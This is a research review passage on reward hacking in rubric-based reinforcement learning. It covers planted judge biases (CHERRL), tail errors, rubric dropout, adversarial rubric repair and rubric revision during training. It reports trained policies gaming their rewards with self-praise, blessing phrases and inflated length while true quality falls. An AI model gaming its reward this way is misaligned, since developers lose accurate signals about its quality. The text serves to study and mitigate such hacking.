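On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02. This fall was more than twice as large when GPT-4o mini was the training judge, and about five times as large on science prompts, so a better judge prevented much of the decline but not all of it.

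This probably happens because rubrics mostly reward what a response includes. Criteria that do this carried 90% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 9%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that responses met from 28% to 43%, but the share of error and unwanted-content criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. The medical responses also became 2.8 times as long. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs, but can't list every false or useless sentence a policy might add, such as Response B's advice about milk.

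The size of this effect depends on how the panel judged without a rubric. It still had to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. These criteria favour the untrained policy's short responses. The trained policy scored higher on HealthBench, but most of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also goes to including particular content. Having doctors compare the responses could show which result better reflects their quality.

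### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows a response's true quality or exactly when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses this formula:

reward = judge's rubric score + 0.5 × b

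Here b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 if not. The feature was a set of words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the response itself. Grouping scores into levels can remove small false differences, but not a bonus this large.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its start to the step when the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

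To explain the timing, they compared successful and unsuccessful responses from the first 60 steps. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a ratio of 0.5 means its odds were half as high in successful responses.

| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| medical, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| medical, set of words | 0.91 | 91 |
| medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
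| instructions, set of words | 1.09 | 116 |
| instructions, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature was more common in good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that, in such cases, learning the task also makes the feature more common. Six runs are too few to establish this, and a feature's rarity may matter as much as its link to quality. Wang and colleagues also suggest that rarity explains why two runs showed no hacking.

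Once the policy had found a bias, how quickly it exploited the bias depended on how easily it could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the words 100% of the time, blessings 99%, self-praise 95%, and the fixed format only 66%. The format spread much more slowly than the other features, and raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 did not make it spread faster.

A bias that the policy starts exploiting late can still do the most harm. Ordinary training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The other two biases that the policy exploited on this task left the score at 43 or 44. Self-praise was also the most harmful bias on the instruction task. On both tasks, a developer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have missed it.

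Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs without information about the planted bias. It found hacking in all six runs and estimated when it started with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Some of a reward's errors do more harm than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the worst are errors among the best responses, because training makes a policy write more of whatever scores highest. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy after training satisfies:

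new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

A smaller β lets the policy move further from where it started. To isolate the effect of errors, Zhang and colleagues assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward has the same spread but may put responses in the wrong order. The average quality after training is then:

average quality = ∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)], with u running from 0 to 1

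Here q(u) is the true quality of a response with reward u. The exponential gives high rewards nearly all the weight. If β is 0.1, responses in the top tenth of rewards grow from 10% of the policy's output to 63%, while those in the bottom tenth shrink to less than 0.01%. Here are the averages for a few kinds of error, starting from 0.50 before training:

| Error in the reward | Quality at β = 0.1 | Quality at β = 0.01 |
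|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| worst half in reverse order | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| best tenth in reverse order | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| best half in reverse order | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Reversing the reward's ranking of the worst half of responses does almost no harm, but reversing its ranking of the best half removes most of the benefit of training, and stronger optimisation makes the result worse. Errors confined to the best tenth do little harm until the policy moves far from its starting point.

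The argument assumes that the reward depends only on true quality, so equally good responses always get the same reward. This assumption leaves out biases like those in CHERRL, where a response gains reward by praising itself. It also leaves out ties between responses of different quality, which are common with rubrics.

The proposed remedy is meant to break such ties. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt, then revises it to distinguish between two excellent responses from stronger models. Repeating this with the two highest-scoring responses each time shifts the comparison towards the best responses. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, along with a few smaller changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

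Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics from several stages of refinement. The first three columns show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the model. The last column shows how often the rubric picked the better of two strong responses, with ties counted as errors.

| Rubric | General | Health | Finance | Accuracy on strong pairs |
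|---|---|---|---|---|
| written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| one pair from a good model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| one pair from an excellent model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| four pairs from an excellent model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| four pairs from 16 strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Those trained on the most refined rubrics declined much later, so refinement delayed hacking but did not prevent it.

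These gains fit the theory but may have other causes. The excellent responses contain medical and financial knowledge that GPT-4.1 may have copied into the rubrics. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged the policies, which could inflate the win rates. However, HealthBench scores rose too, from 0.300 to 0.351. The remedy also requires responses from stronger models and several revisions of every rubric.

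### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can more easily exploit a criterion that earns reward at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at each step. All responses to a prompt share the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The method needs no extra judge calls because the judge already grades the whole rubric in one call.

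Yang and colleagues' explanation is that dropout adds the most noise to responses that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two responses each lead their group by one point, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth a quarter of a point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average half a point, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The extra noise should slow the learning of narrow tricks, but also of legitimate requirements that rest on one criterion, such as a correct dose.

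The researchers trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade them on separate benchmarks. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Benchmark | Full rubric, peak | Full rubric, steps 400–600 | Half dropped, peak | Half dropped, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
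| ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduces the decline after the peak but does not stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16 points from its peak to step 600 with dropout, and 22 points with the full rubric. A developer who could recognise the peak and stop training there would gain little from dropout, at least on medical prompts. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

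Nearly all these results come from single runs. The researchers repeated only one setup, training the 4-billion-parameter policy twice on medical prompts with half the criteria dropped. Those runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, while the run with the full rubric scored 23.2. The medical gains may therefore be due to chance, but the seven-point gain on ResearchQA is harder to explain that way.

Dropping similar criteria together, so that a near-copy can't keep rewarding the same trick, added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain also depends on which runs are compared. It comes from the later pair of medical runs with the 4-billion-parameter policy. In the earlier pair, dropping criteria independently scored 1.1 points higher.

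### Repairing rubrics before training

Another approach looks for weaknesses before the policy can find them. RubricArmor, introduced by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Rubric Armor*, repeats these steps up to seven times for each prompt:

1. One model writes a bad answer that is meant to pass every criterion.
2. The judge applies the rubric. If the answer passes, another model checks, without seeing the rubric, that the fault is real and serious.
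3. A third model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The judge confirms that the answer now fails, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria remain.

For the medicine rubric, a successful attack might produce Response B, and the repair might be a new criterion against mixing the dose into a full bottle. Because the attack uses a real judge, it can also expose wording that the judge applies too generously, as with Response A.

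The repaired rubrics picked the better response in 77.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets. Rubrics written directly from the prompt reached 70.1%, and those from the *Chasing the Tail* method reached 74.0%. When the model described possible faults without writing a bad answer, the rubrics reached only 71.7%. The number of criteria barely changed, so the gain didn't come from longer rubrics.

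The improvement in trained policies was smaller. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 28.9% before training to 31.9% with *Chasing the Tail* rubrics and 33.6% with repaired ones. Without the adjustment, the two methods were about equal, at 40.0% and 39.6%. Yang and colleagues take this pattern as indirect evidence of less hacking, since longer answers are a common way to exploit a judge. The evidence is indirect because the scores come from finished policies and don't show whether the reward and real quality diverged during training.

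The method requires several rounds of model calls for every rubric, but developers do this only once per rubric. It also relies on a language model to confirm each fault, so a mistaken confirmation can add a bad criterion.

### Revising rubrics during training

Repairing a rubric in advance can't prevent tricks that appear only as the policy changes. Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric revises both the reward and the rubric. The judge gives three scores for each criterion, based on whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content, and supports its claims, and only the lowest score counts. After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the types of criteria the policy fails most often. It also rewrites unclear criteria, but keeps a new wording only if it improves agreement with a panel of reference judges and preserves the original requirement.

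Two more additions make responses depend on the facts of the case. Each prompt has a second version with one important fact changed, such as the patient's age. On some tasks, a small language model answers multiple-choice questions using only the response, and its accuracy is part of the reward.

The results for Qwen3-4B show how much depends on the baseline:

| Training | PubMedQA accuracy | HealthBench-Hard accuracy score |
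|---|---|---|
| none | 52.6 | 8.8 |
| GRPO, fixed rubric | 72.4 | 10.6 |
| Dr. GRPO, no rubric revision | 76.6 | 13.3 |
| MetaRubric | 78.4 | 13.0 |

MetaRubric clearly beats ordinary GRPO, but Dr. GRPO achieves most of that gain without revising anything. Dr. GRPO is a variant that, among other changes, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. On PubMedQA, MetaRubric led the best alternative by only 0.2 to 1.8 points across three base models, and each result comes from a single run.

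Fan and Yoon also tried training a new policy on the final rubric from the start. The policy scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, hardly better than no training and below the 10.6 from ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. They suggest that the sequence of revisions matters because each one targets the policy's current errors. If so, developers can't reuse the finished rubric and must repeat the extra judging and revision in every run.

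### Criteria compared with a single learned score

Explicit criteria plausibly reduce hacking, because a rubric should give no credit for a feature that none of its criteria mention, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can learn to reward it anyway. But the judge can still be biased, and a list of desirable content lets the policy easily earn reward by adding more content. Yang and colleagues note in *Rubric Dropout* that quality rises and then falls under rubric rewards, as it does under learned reward models.

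In the closest comparison in these studies, a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on GPT-4.1's preferences between responses to 5,000 health prompts. They then used these models to train the same policy they had trained with rubrics, with the same GRPO settings.

| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, pairs written by the policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
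| Bradley-Terry, pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Bradley-Terry, both sets of pairs | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| rubric refined with four diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

A rubric written from the prompt did no better than a learned score. Refined rubrics did better on both measures. They also benefited from strong models' responses, whereas the Bradley-Terry model trained only on such responses got worse. This supports using rubrics when good examples come from other models.

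The experiment provides little evidence about hacking because it reports only final scores. It also used different scoring models, with GPT-4.1 mini applying the rubrics and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters producing the learned score. The earlier checklist experiments also measured only finished policies. A direct test would build both rewards on the same base model, train policies equally far from their starting point, and have people judge the responses throughout training.
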